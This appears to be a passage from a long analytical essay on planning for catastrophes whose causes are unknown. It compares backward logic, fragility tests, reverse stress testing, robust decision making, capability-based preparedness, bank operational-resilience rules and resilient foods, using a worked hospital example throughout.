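Backward logic, which Wright and Goodwin proposed in 2009, replaces the opening stages of intuitive logics. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns set it out in four steps in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*.

1. The group lists what the organisation wants to achieve.
2. For each objective, it imagines the best and worst results that are still plausible.
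3. It lists what could produce each extreme and traces the chain of causes.
4. It asks whether the result could plausibly be more extreme still. If so, it goes back to step 3. If not, it writes down why.

The group then ranks the causes, alone and in combination, by how much they widen the range of results, and writes stories around the most important ones. The cause is therefore open only at the start. Wright and Goodwin compare this method with an engineer's fault tree. They cite evidence that reliability analysis improves when engineers combine fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from a fault.

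The hospital group might begin with a month in which intensive care treats 70 per cent of its usual patients, then lower the figure to half, then to none. If someone objects that the unit could never lose power completely because the hospital has four generators, the procedure requires them to write the objection down. A colleague who reads it may notice that all four generators draw on one fuel tank and that the fuel lorry uses the same road as the medicines, which the story about nurses' pay would not have revealed.

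Step 4 has the same weakness as intuitive logics, because the group stops when a result no longer seems plausible. The group could ask for "surprising" results instead, since Derbyshire and colleagues got wider ranges for house prices with that wording. The written reasons are a better safeguard, because an outsider can check them.

To demonstrate the method, Wright and Goodwin imagine a London taxi firm whose profits depend partly on how fast the underground trains run. A 30-minute train journey is unlikely to drop below 20 minutes without new technology, but it could easily become much longer, for instance if terrorism led to searches of passengers' bags. The firm would then want to put more taxis on the road quickly. Terrorists had bombed the underground in 2005, so this cause was already on people's minds, and Wright and Goodwin list terrorism among the media worries that participants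 keep putting into scenarios. The biggest shocks to London's taxi drivers in the following years were Uber, which arrived in 2012, and the lockdowns of 2020. A real group with two days to spend might have thought of something like them, but a demonstration of about a page cannot show whether it would.

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns argue that backward logic serves two of the three aims of scenario work, helping people understand causes and challenge conventional thinking. They do not credit it with the third, improving decisions. The closest experimental support is the finding that people explain an event more fully, though not necessarily more accurately, when they imagine it has already happened.

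### What people would do, whatever the cause

Planners can sometimes learn a lot from considering an effect without knowing its cause. Wright and Goodwin suppose that some unknown event has ended international air travel. Managers would still want to meet colleagues abroad, so video conferencing would grow enormously. Eleven years later, the pandemic cut international air travel by about three-quarters, and video conferencing did grow enormously. One success is weak evidence, particularly since the inference was not hard. Because it left out the cause, the inference also missed that people would hold video calls with colleagues who lived in the same town.

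The reasoning works because human needs change more slowly than technology. Wright and Goodwin reply to Taleb that his medieval scholar could not have predicted electricity but could have expected people to go on wanting warmth, light and safety. They recommend asking how each party affected by an event would pursue its own interests. In a later version of the method, outsiders play each party and say how they would react as the scenario unfolds.

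At the hospital, somebody playing the fuel supplier might point out that the water company, the police and the ambulance service all have contracts promising them priority, so the hospital's ten days of fuel might not be enough. Role-playing has some experimental support. Wright and Goodwin cite a 2002 study by Kesten Green in which university students played the parties to six conflicts and forecast the outcomes accurately. However, those students were acting out specific disputes and knew who was on each side.

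### A portfolio of different crises

Backward logic still produces stories of cause and effect, so Wright and Goodwin add a separate list for shocks that no such story covers, an idea they take from crisis management. Christine Pearson and colleagues observed in 1997 that many organisations prepare for the crisis they think most likely or most damaging, and advised them to compile a "crisis portfolio" instead, a set of crises that each need a different response.

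The useful part of this advice is to choose crises by the response they require. A hospital that prepares for a storm, a burst river bank and a broken dam rehearses the same response three times. A better set might be a flood, an epidemic and a contaminated batch of medicine, because each would change how the hospital got through its month. Moving the remaining staff into the building solves the transport problem in a flood, but in an epidemic it could infect them all. The fourteen days of medicines are a useful reserve in both cases, but dangerous if the stock is contaminated. A scenario about only one of these crises would not show that the responses conflict.

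To build the list, a group can brainstorm or ask specialists about dangers in their own fields. It can also use a red team, whose members plan how they would damage the organisation, though red teams mostly come up with sabotage. Wright and Goodwin then suggest filtering the list by perceived likelihood and impact. This could remove many of the important events the list is meant to include, since people give them a probability close to zero. The hospital group dropped the cyberattack because of a ranking like this. It seems safer to filter by whether a crisis would need a response that nothing else on the list needs.

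Bengston (2023) sorts unlikely, high-impact events by how detectable they are in advance in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*. He places the coronavirus pandemic "in plain sight" because epidemiologists had warned about one for years. He describes the attack on Pearl Harbor as "on the horizon" because analysts might have picked it out from thousands of signals with imagination and careful analysis. Other events are "over the horizon", and no method would detect them. A portfolio can include events of the first two kinds, but the hospital can plan only for the effects of the third.

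### Choosing measures that suit several causes

No organisation can prepare for everything on such a list, so Wright and Goodwin propose three checks on each option. It should be flexible, so that managers can expand or shrink it later. It should be diversified, relying on different technology, production or customers from the organisation's main activity. In their example, a company in "the face-to-face communication business" would survive a shock that ruined a company that only flew aeroplanes. The option should also be insurable against extreme losses.

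A contract to hire extra generators would pass the check for flexibility. A second supplier of medicines adds diversity if it uses a different warehouse and road. Insurance is harder, because a payout that arrives in spring cannot staff a ward in December. The closest substitute is an agreement with a neighbouring hospital to take each other's patients. That agreement works in the story about a local pay dispute. If the scenario doesn't specify what caused the loss of power, staff and supplies, the director has to ask how large an area is affected, and she may find that the neighbouring hospital has lost power too.

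The checks can form a simple list or part of a scoring system. In one system that Wright and colleagues describe, planners rank every combination of strategy and scenario from best to worst for each objective, add up the ranks for each strategy and provisionally choose the one with the best total. The ranks don't show how bad a bad result is. Suppose one hospital plan works very well in a flood and a storm but leads to total closure in an epidemic, while another works tolerably in all three. The six results rank 1, 2 and 6 for the first plan and 3, 4 and 5 for the second. Lower totals are better, so planners would provisionally choose the first plan, with 9, over the second, with 12, despite the closure. For tail risks, the director should look at each plan's worst result before adding up the ranks.

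We know little from experience about whether these methods help. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, note that popular writing on scenarios mostly reports successes. They agree that robust strategies tend to need flexibility and spare resources, such as contracts with get-out clauses. This advice is sensible, but it rests on reasoning rather than on a comparison of organisations that did and did not follow it.

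### Harm that grows faster than the shock

Derbyshire and Wright's "antifragile" method of 2014 goes further than backward logic because it omits causation. They present it as a step-by-step procedure that planners can use in place of scenario planning or alongside it. Planners examine the organisation itself, particularly how badly disturbance would hurt it, rather than asking what might happen.

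In *Antifragile planning*, Blečić and Cecchini (2020) use Taleb's terms. They call something fragile if shocks and disorder can damage it but never benefit it, robust or resilient if it withstands disturbance, and antifragile if it gains from disturbance. Taleb's test for fragility is whether harm grows faster than the shock that causes it.

The hospital can apply Taleb's test without a story about the cause. The director picks something the hospital depends on, varies the length of the interruption and records the harm. If the hospital has enough medicine for fourteen days and must cancel 20 treatments for each further day, interruptions of ten and fourteen days cause no cancellations, and one of eighteen days causes 80. Two interruptions of fourteen days therefore cause no cancellations, while one of ten days and one of eighteen cause 80, although both pairs total 28 days. If h(x) is the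 harm from an interruption of x days, the hospital is fragile around x when the average of h(x − d) and h(x + d) is greater than h(x). Here the average of h(10) and h(18) is 40, while h(14) is zero.

The test shows that harm would rise sharply if an interruption lasted even slightly longer than the hospital's fourteen days of stock, an amount that would seem exactly right to a manager who looked only at average delays. It requires no estimate of how likely a long interruption is and no assumption about its cause. The same exercise can show where small disturbances help. For example, if the hospital runs on its generators for an hour every month, it will find faulty switches while mains power is still available.

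Derbyshire and Wright illustrated their method but did not test it. A search for fragility also requires a list, but of needs rather than causes. The director has to think of medicines, fuel and staff before she can vary them, and if she forgets water, she will not learn how many hours the hospital can last without it. A list of needs is still easier to complete than a list of causes, because the director can inspect what the hospital uses, and most of it appears in the accounts.

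### Starting from the failure of a bank

Reverse stress testing has been used much more widely than the methods described so far, because regulators made it compulsory. In an ordinary stress test, a bank chooses a shock, such as a 20 per cent fall in house prices, and calculates whether it would survive. In a reverse stress test, the bank assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure.

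The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's regulator, introduced the requirement in 2009. Firms had to test their business plans to failure by identifying a range of circumstances that would make the plans unviable and assessing how likely those circumstances were. If the risk of failure was unacceptably high, a firm had to take steps to prevent or reduce that risk. The regulator defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer carry on its business, which may happen well before it runs out of money.

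An invented example shows why the definition matters. A bank has £5 billion of spare capital and loses £250 million for every 1 per cent fall in house prices, so it can survive a fall of 20 per cent. It also has £30 billion of borrowing to renew within three months and £12 billion in cash. If lenders withdraw more than 40 per cent of that borrowing, the bank fails, even if every customer is still paying their mortgage. This is true whether the lenders are worried about house prices, a fraud or a rumour.

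Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, failed in much this way in 2007. It relied on borrowing from financial markets, and when they dried up that August it could not replace the money. Customers queued to withdraw their savings in September. Its mortgages were mostly sound, and weeks earlier the regulator had approved a change that let it hold less capital against them. Witnesses from the bank later told Parliament that nobody could have foreseen all its sources of funding closing together. A reverse stress test would have required the board to notice that the bank could not survive such a closure, without having to foresee the cause, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

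Under the regulator's definition, the hospital could fail well before day ten, when the fuel runs out and the director might assume the catastrophe begins. The intensive-care unit fails when the twenty-fifth nurse stays away, which could happen on the first morning with a full tank. In the earlier story, the hospital turned ambulances away only at Christmas, because the plot reached that point through months of gradual decline.

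Widespread use shows that regulators value the method, but not that it prevents failures. It is hard to count the banks that found a weakness and repaired it in time. Banks also have a motive to do the exercise badly, because a bank that tells its supervisor it could easily fail may have to hold more capital. Its staff may therefore choose a scenario in which it fails only if several far-fetched events happen on the same day. British regulators have since applied similar reasoning to services such as payments, under rules on operational resilience.

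### One plan in thousands of futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, uses a computer to test a plan against more combinations of assumptions than a workshop could. Analysts define what would count as failure, build a model of the situation, and run the plan through thousands of these combinations. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. The analysts revise the plan and run it again. They do not need to agree on probabilities at the outset, and at the end they can ask the narrower question of how likely the conditions for failure are.

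The largest well-known application concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the south-western United States. In *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), David Groves and colleagues at RAND combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the authorities would run the reservoirs. That made 23,508 futures, each running to 2060. One test of failure was whether Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, would fall below 1,000 feet above sea level.

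The researchers found that Lake Mead was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and included an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The flow had averaged roughly 15 million over the previous century, so the lower basin was at risk even if the climate only repeated the drier parts of its recorded history. The upper states would fail to deliver enough water downstream under harsher conditions, with a long-term average below 13.8 million and an eight-year drought averaging below 11.2 million.

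These conditions don't specify causes. A natural drought and a warming climate both count if they reduce the flow by the same amount, so people who disagreed about climate change could still agree about when the plan would fail. The warning was also reasonable. By July 2022 Lake Mead had fallen to about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since engineers first filled it in the 1930s.

A small version for the hospital needs only three uncertain quantities. The power cut and the halt in deliveries each last between 3 and 30 days, in steps of 3, and between 5 and 50 per cent of nurses are absent, in steps of 5. Ten values for each quantity give 1,000 futures. The hospital fails if more nurses are absent than it can manage without, if the medicines run out, or if the power cut and the halt in deliveries both outlast the fuel.

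| Plan | Futures survived, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Present plan | 198 |
| Fuel for 20 days instead of 10 | 240 |
| Medicines for 28 days instead of 14 | 288 |
| More fuel and more medicines | 468 |
| Training so that the unit can run with 40 per cent absent | 264 |
| All three measures | 624 |

Extra fuel alone saves the hospital in 42 more futures, and extra medicines alone save it in 90 more. Together they save it in 270 more, about twice the sum, because a hospital with electricity but no medicines still fails. Planners working from a story about a storm that cuts the power would have recommended only fuel. Scenario discovery would also show that deliveries stop for more than two weeks in 600 of the 802 failures under the present plan.

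The count weights every combination equally, so it is not a probability. It can also draw attention away from the most extreme futures. With all three measures, the hospital survives more than three times as many futures as before, but it still fails in the month that began this exercise, because the medicines last only 28 days and the fuel only 20. A director who wanted the hospital to survive that month would have to look at more than the total.

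Some experimental evidence suggests that presenting uncertainty this way changes decisions. In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues asked people to use a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Some saw the uncertainty as a set of scenarios and others saw it as a probability forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those given scenarios more often chose a strategy that performed well across the whole range of possible futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. Unlike this approach, most of the other methods have not been tested with a comparison group. But the experiment only tested how people respond to scenarios they are given, not whether the full procedure finds dangers that other methods miss.

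### Shocks in a web of influences

Each quantity varied separately in the 1,000 futures, but in a real emergency the quantities affect one another, since nurses cannot travel without fuel and drivers cannot deliver without roads and staff to unload. Cross-impact balance is a method for tracing these effects. Experts list the main factors, give each a few possible states, and score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or discourages each state of another. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state that receives the highest total score from the states of the other factors.

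*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) adds disruptive shocks to this method. At each period, a computer adjusts the factors one at a time until they form a consistent combination, start to repeat earlier combinations or reach a step limit. Ross also measures how far each period's scenario is from consistency, using each factor's margin. The margin is the score of the factor's present state minus the score of the best alternative, and a negative margin means that the other factors favor a different state.

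Suppose the hospital has three factors, power, staff and supplies, each either normal or failed. Each normal factor adds one point to the normal state of the other two, and each failed factor adds one point to their failed state. When all three are normal, each has a margin of 2 − 0 = 2, and nothing changes. If a shock knocks out only the power, its margin is 0 − 2 = −2, so it returns to normal. Until it does, staff and supplies each receive one point for normal and one for failed, and they stay normal because a tie counts as consistent.

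If the shock knocks out both power and supplies, staff receive two points towards failure and none towards normal, so they fail too. All three factors then have a margin of 2 again, and the collapse sustains itself. Repairing only the power doesn't help, because it fails again without staff and supplies. The hospital has to restore two factors at once. A forward story might include the collapse, but it probably wouldn't show that one more loss made recovery so much harder, or that the cause of the two losses made no difference.

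Ross proposes four kinds of run so that analysts can see why outcomes differ as well as how much. The first applies one stronger disturbance in a single period. In the second, the analyst changes the strength of the shocks and the whole table of influences to represent a different "world", such as a hospital with its own solar panels. The third draws the influences at random from an uncertain table, in case the experts have misjudged them. The fourth uses only random disturbances, for comparison.

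The paper illustrates these runs with a decarbonisation pathway, using data from panels of experts simulated by an AI. Ross cautions that the frequencies of outcomes across runs are not probabilities, and that the method amounts to structured expert judgement carried forward through time. The scores do not justify basing policy on the resulting pathways. That warning applies even more strongly when the judgements come from simulated experts.

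### Familiar causes and missing factors

People may still assume a cause when a scenario leaves it out. A director who pictures a snowstorm will assume that the fuel lorries return when the road is clear, and that her nurses are at home and willing to help. Neither assumption would hold in an epidemic or a war. A reader could challenge the snowstorm if she had written it into the scenario, but if she wrote only "no deliveries for a month", nobody else can tell that she is assuming one.

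Wright and Goodwin recommend a worksheet of questions to expose such assumptions, including what the scenarios leave out, what they play down, and whether competitors or customers would see the matter differently. A more demanding check is to finish the plan, then give several groups a different cause each and have them look for the parts of the plan that their cause would break. Players in RAND's exercise on the robot attack did something similar when they reconsidered the same damage with different culprits.

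Computed futures have a similar weakness, which can be hard to see when there are many of them. The hospital model leaves out the water supply. If a mains failure closed the hospital within two days, the hospital would fail in all 1,000 futures, including the 624 it survives after spending money on all three measures. Running a million combinations of the same three quantities would not reveal this. The Colorado study varied river flow, demand and reservoir operation, so it could identify conditions for failure only in terms of those three. Ross's uncertain tables vary how strongly the listed factors affect each other, but add no new factors. A thousand computed futures can therefore be limited in the same way as four workshop stories built from the same two clusters, although a computer explores the combinations it is given far more thoroughly than people can.

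### Lost chances to prevent the disaster

Planners who begin with a month of no power may also accept too readily that the month will come. Hancock made this complaint about Britain's influenza strategy. Suppose the hospital has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing power, staff and supplies for a month, and that 0.6 percentage points of that risk come from river floods that would disable a single electricity substation and close the main road. Reserves that carry the hospital through half of all such months would reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.5 per cent. Moving the substation uphill and raising the road would reduce it to 0.4 per cent. Combining these changes with the reserves would reduce it to 0.2 per cent.

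Some of these methods are more likely than others to miss the substation. Backward logic returns to causes at step 3, and the banking rules required firms to assess how likely they were to fail and to prevent it if they could. A search for fragility would reveal the ten days of fuel but not the river. The computed futures in the hospital's model would not reveal the river either, because they begin with the power already off. The substation belongs to the electricity company, so a director who never asks what might cut the power has no reason to call the company.

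## How well broad resilience works as an alternative

A hospital director can decide how long her wards must be able to run without power, even if she doesn't know what might cut it. Supporters of broad resilience would prepare whole societies in the same way for the loss of food, electricity, medical care or government. Governments and financial regulators have practised this for years, so there is more experience to judge it by than for backward logic or searches for fragility, though less than you would expect from the money spent.

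### Three chances to stop an extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a danger must get past before it can kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Resilience ordinarily has a broader meaning, keeping essential functions going, which includes much of what the paper calls response.

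Let c be the probability that a particular danger causes a catastrophe by some date, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Suppose, using invented figures, that for an engineered virus c is 20 per cent, g is 25 per cent and e is 2 per cent. Their product, p, is then 0.1 per cent. Halving any of the three probabilities halves p, but taking one percentage point off c lowers p only to 0.095 per cent, while taking one point off e lowers it to 0.05 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times with the money they have.

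For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because almost nothing could contain the effects after impact, so they would spend nothing on containment and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most other dangers, they recommend spending on all three layers, but only if the budget is fairly large, because the first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest. Suppose the first halving of c costs £1 million, the second £2 million, the third £4 million and the fourth £8 million, and that the first halving of g or of e costs £3 million. With £3 million, the best choice is to halve c twice, which cuts p to a quarter. With £9 million, the best choice is to halve c twice and g and e once each, which cuts p to a sixteenth. Spending the £9 million on prevention alone would cut p only to an eighth.

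This advice suits people who want to avoid extinction. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is c × g, or 5 per cent, and halving e does not reduce it. Anyone mainly concerned about the billions who would die in such a catastrophe should spend on the first two layers.

The formula also treats the layers separately, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise as a simplification. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. They cite the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport had diverted planes to a second, which became so crowded that aircraft had to taxi along the runway, where two collided. Wars and poor international cooperation can also weaken every layer without threatening extinction themselves, so reducing war and improving cooperation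 lowers many risks at once.

The framework supports broad resilience most clearly where it sorts dangers by how they would kill the last survivors. An asteroid strike and a nuclear war set off by a false alarm have very different causes, but both could darken the sky and make harvests fail. Being able to grow food with little sunlight would help people after either one.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

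Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, an argument they first published in 2018, think that research on human extinction has concentrated too much on hazards, meaning external dangers such as the asteroid or the virus. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people likely to succumb to a hazard, and exposure is the contact between the weakness and the hazard. An earthquake threatens a town only if its buildings could collapse and are in an earthquake zone. Cooke, who introduces these ideas to forecasters in an online essay, warns that the formula is for listing the parts of a risk and that nobody should put numbers into it. The list is useful because it suggests more ways to reduce the risk. Engineers cannot stop an earthquake, but they can strengthen the buildings or put them somewhere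 else.

Liu and colleagues think that attention to hazards hides dangers that have no spectacular beginning. Much of the world depends on a few staple crops, and many electricity grids are centralised and built alike, so a modest shock could do immense damage. They also worry that a neat technical remedy, such as more vaccine factories, lets politicians believe they have dealt with the problem. Even if people ended both pandemics and nuclear war, they might still succumb to social strife or ecosystem collapse a few decades later. The United Nations has since taken up part of this approach. According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, the UN's disaster office published a report in 2023 on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

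Some vulnerabilities exist because nobody has acted, some because people acted carelessly, and some because people wanted them. Governments that keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning accept a higher risk of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. People had cultural, historical and economic reasons for living there. Anyone who proposes removing a vulnerability may therefore find that others want to keep it.

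Liu and his co-authors make a good case that hazards are only part of the problem, but give little help in deciding what to do first. Their table of vulnerabilities runs from ageing and the laws of physics to flaws in computer chips and social norms about family size, and a planner could add almost anything to it. They also draw on historical societies that collapsed after small shocks, but societies that survived similar shocks are easier to overlook. They admit that the extra complexity makes responses harder to design and that trying to fix one vulnerability may create another. They also concede that people can deal with the most extreme hazards only directly. Stronger institutions would not help anybody survive a physics experiment that made this part of the universe uninhabitable.

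### From fifteen scenarios to thirty-two capabilities

The United States has run the longest large-scale trial of moving away from scenarios. After the September 2001 attacks, the George W. Bush administration based its emergency planning on fifteen National Planning Scenarios. Twelve described attacks, with weapons such as a nuclear device, anthrax and nerve gas. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Officials worked out which tasks each scenario would require, then listed the capabilities that states and cities would need to carry them out. A capability here means the combined people, plans, equipment, training and practice needed to perform a task to a set standard.

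In March 2011 Barack Obama issued a directive that kept the capabilities but gave the scenarios a much smaller role. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* traces the idea to military planning. Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, had recommended building abilities that suit many possible challenges within a limited budget. He thought planners who relied on specific scenarios became fixated on "particular enemies, particular wars, and particular assumptions about those wars". The new policy listed 32 core capabilities, including mass search and rescue, emergency communications, cybersecurity and housing. A columnist for Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, wrote at the time that the emphasis on the fifteen scenarios was "all but gone".

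The new policy differed less from Bush's than it appeared to. Bush's officials had already produced a list of 34 capabilities, and the Heritage Foundation's *Two Steps Backward* criticized the new directive for adopting nearly the same approach without mentioning that list. Officials also continued to use scenarios. According to a draft of the new policy, they had used a "meta-scenario" to decide what the country needed for response and recovery. Craig Fugate, then the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), described a catastrophe that struck seven million people across 25,000 square miles and killed 190,000 of them in the first hours. The final version of the policy mentioned only a "no-notice, cascading incident". In effect, officials had replaced fifteen scenarios with one that specified the damage precisely but left the cause vague.

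States and cities also use scenarios to judge how prepared they are. According to *National Preparedness* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), they first choose threats that are reasonably likely and would strain them most. They then estimate the effects of those threats and compare their capabilities with the estimates. A state or city that overlooks a type of disaster at the first step may therefore overestimate its preparedness, as it would if it relied on a set of written scenarios.

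### What American auditors found

Between 2013 and 2018, states, cities and other recipients spent $8.3 billion of FEMA's preparedness grants. GAO found that $7.3 billion went to preventing terrorism, responding to emergencies, and abilities useful in every area of preparedness, such as planning and public warnings. States already rated themselves highest on these. One of their lowest-rated abilities was housing people after a disaster. In 2013, 56 per cent of the ratings for it fell in the lowest category, and in 2017, 51 per cent still did. For cybersecurity the figure was 46 per cent. The ratings revealed serious weaknesses without anyone having to predict a particular disaster, which counts in the system's favour, but officials had done little to repair them. British and American officials were no better at acting on the lessons of their scenario exercises.

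The sources of the money help explain the pattern. In 2019 the two largest grant programmes, both created to deal with terrorism, had $1,005 million between them, while the programme for all hazards had $315 million. Recipients could spend the terrorism grants in ways that also helped with floods or fires, but 76 per cent of the money in the three main programmes was still tied to terrorism.

Some general capabilities proved useful. When Hurricane Florence flooded North Carolina in 2018, staff in Onslow County's emergency operations centre coordinated the rescue of about 700 people by county teams, the National Guard, the Marines and others. In Craven County, a similar centre helped officials keep wells running and decide which hospitals and shops should get electricity first. The same staff could do this work after an earthquake. But the accounts of both centres come from the officials themselves,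 and GAO did not compare these counties with others that had no such centres.

Nobody has shown to what extent higher ratings reduce the damage from disasters. The states rated themselves, and FEMA completed reviews for only 29 per cent of the disasters from 2017 to 2019. FEMA produced its first assessment of the federal government's own capabilities in 2022, according to a GAO update. The gap is larger in health, where GAO found that the US health department did not collect information on whether states and cities had the 19 public health and health care capabilities it recommends.

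General capacity to handle epidemics seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that a government will use it well. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on this capacity, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had many more COVID-19 deaths than countries with lower scores. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for countries' age structures and for uncounted deaths, and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths on average. The United States remained a striking exception.

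Capacity also disappears without continued funding. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) warns that recent staff cuts, made without proper planning, may leave the agency less ready for disasters. Losing staff would also hurt a government that had written excellent scenarios, but it does more harm to a policy that relies on trained staff.

American policy may now be moving back towards specific threats. In the executive order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, signed on 18 March 2025, Donald Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policies and asked officials to recommend a "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". The National Association of Counties understood this to mean choosing infrastructure investments according to risk (*White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*). This is sensible if officials know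 which risks are largest, but dropping unlikely events from the list would be dangerous.

### How long a bank may be out of service

British financial regulators ask firms to prepare for disruption without predicting its cause. They saw a long disruption begin in April 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system and many customers could not use their accounts properly. Service did not return fully to normal until December, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

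The new rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to comply fully. A firm has to do four things:

1. Name its important services, such as letting customers make payments.
2. Set an "impact tolerance" for each, the longest disruption it could allow before causing intolerable harm to customers or endangering the financial system.
3. Record the staff, technology, buildings and suppliers that each service depends on.
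4. Test whether it could stay within the tolerance during "severe but plausible" disruption.

Reverse stress testing requires a bank to identify what could destroy it, while these rules require it to assume that a service has stopped and work out how soon that service must restart.

The fourth step requires scenarios, but regulators describe them mainly by what the firm has lost. In their guidance, they suggest corrupted data, missing staff, unusable buildings, failed technology and a supplier that can no longer deliver. A bank can practise working after losing its main data centre without deciding whether a flood or a fire destroyed it. This is probably the closest regulators have come to a compromise between scenarios and broad resilience.

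The cause of a disruption sometimes still matters. After a power cut, a bank should restore payments as soon as it can. But if somebody has corrupted its records, a quick restart could send thousands of payments to the wrong people, and missing the time limit for restoring payments might do less harm. In 2022, the Bank of England tested banks' defences against a scenario in which payments data had been corrupted. A bank that had prepared only for "payments unavailable for a day" would not have known whether to restart quickly or wait.

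Firms also set their own tolerances, so a bank that allows itself three days will pass a test it would have failed with a one-day limit. Their managers judge which scenarios are "plausible", and they have a reason to leave out severe ones because they must pay to prepare for any they include.

In March 2025, just before the final deadline, the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from nine large banks and building societies. The firms had reported at least 158 computer failures over about two years, totalling 803 hours of disruption. These figures are unflattering, but they do not show that the rules had failed, because the average failure lasted about five hours, which may have been within many firms' tolerances, and there was no comparable count from before the rules. Ordinary failures also cannot show how banks would cope with an attack that disabled several of them at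 once.

### Feeding people without sunlight

The loss of the world's harvests is a much harder case. Soot from burning cities, ash and sulphur from a huge volcanic eruption, or dust from an asteroid impact could block sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Their most severe scenario put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cut the calories from crops by about 90 per cent. The amount of soot a real war would produce is very uncertain.

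The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research charity led by the engineer David Denkenberger, studies foods that people could still produce in a disaster, such as cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In 2024, Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues modelled one of the simplest, seaweed, and found that farms in tropical seas could grow the equivalent of 45 per cent of human food demand within 9 to 14 months, though some of it would have to go to animals and fuel. In their model, seaweed grew better after larger nuclear wars because the cooling brought more nutrients to the surface.

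Writing down what people would eat each month makes obvious two problems that are easy to overlook in a list of resilient foods: a gap in food supplies and a dependence on trade. Grain stocks equal three to four months of normal use, so people would have to survive at least another five months before seaweed arrived in quantity. Governments could ration food and give people the grain that normally feeds livestock, but they would have to start almost immediately. Countries would also have to keep trading, perhaps just after a nuclear war. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, published by Morgan Rivers and colleagues in 2024, includes this condition in its title. A programme meant to work whatever the cause may therefore still need a step-by-step scenario to test it.

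Estimates of the value of this work start from very large expected death tolls. In 2016 Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce assumed a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that cut world food production by 10 per cent, with about 500 million expected deaths if it happened. They concluded that planning and research would cost at most $400 for each life saved. The cost can be this low because the assumptions imply five million expected deaths a year, or 100 million over twenty years. For example, a $100 million programme that prevented only 1 per cent of those deaths would save a million lives, at $100 each.

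The result of this calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the disaster were a tenth as likely and killed a tenth as many people, and the programme prevented a tenth as large a share of the deaths, each life saved would cost $100,000, compared with roughly $5,000 for good malaria charities. There is no record against which to check any of the three assumptions. The number of deaths is especially uncertain, since a 10 per cent shortfall need not starve anybody if rich countries feed less grain to animals and help poor countries buy the grain this frees up.

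In 2022 Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Pearce compared resilient foods with AI safety research as ways to protect humanity's long-term future. They ran their model many thousands of times, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range of values. In the version based partly on a survey of risk researchers, there was about 99 per cent confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety, falling to about 86 per cent for the hundred-millionth dollar. These percentages cover only uncertainty within the model, and the researchers were much less confident in the conclusion because the long-term future is so hard to predict. Denkenberger also leads a charity that would benefit from the spending. The estimates of AI risk predate the rapid progress in AI since 2022, so an updated comparison might give a different result.

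The research has also found that "food, whatever the cause" is too broad a goal. An attack on electricity grids or an extreme pandemic could stop industry without reducing sunlight. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated in 2024 that crop yields would then fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year and by 35 to 48 per cent once stocks of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel ran out. Factories that turn gas into protein could feed people in a nuclear winter but would be useless without electricity. Farmers who lost the use of their tractors would need hand tools and draught animals, which would do little good in the frozen fields of a nuclear winter. Planners therefore need to know whether they are preparing for a loss of sunlight or a loss of industry, even if they don't need to know who started the war or attacked the grid.

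### Refuges for the last survivors

Refuges are the extreme form of resilience, because they protect very few people and are meant only to prevent extinction. In 2015 the philosopher Karim Jebari applied principles from engineering safety to human survival and suggested "isolated, self-sufficient, and continuously manned underground refuges". People would have to live in them all the time, because those who entered only after a warning might bring in a virus with a long incubation period.

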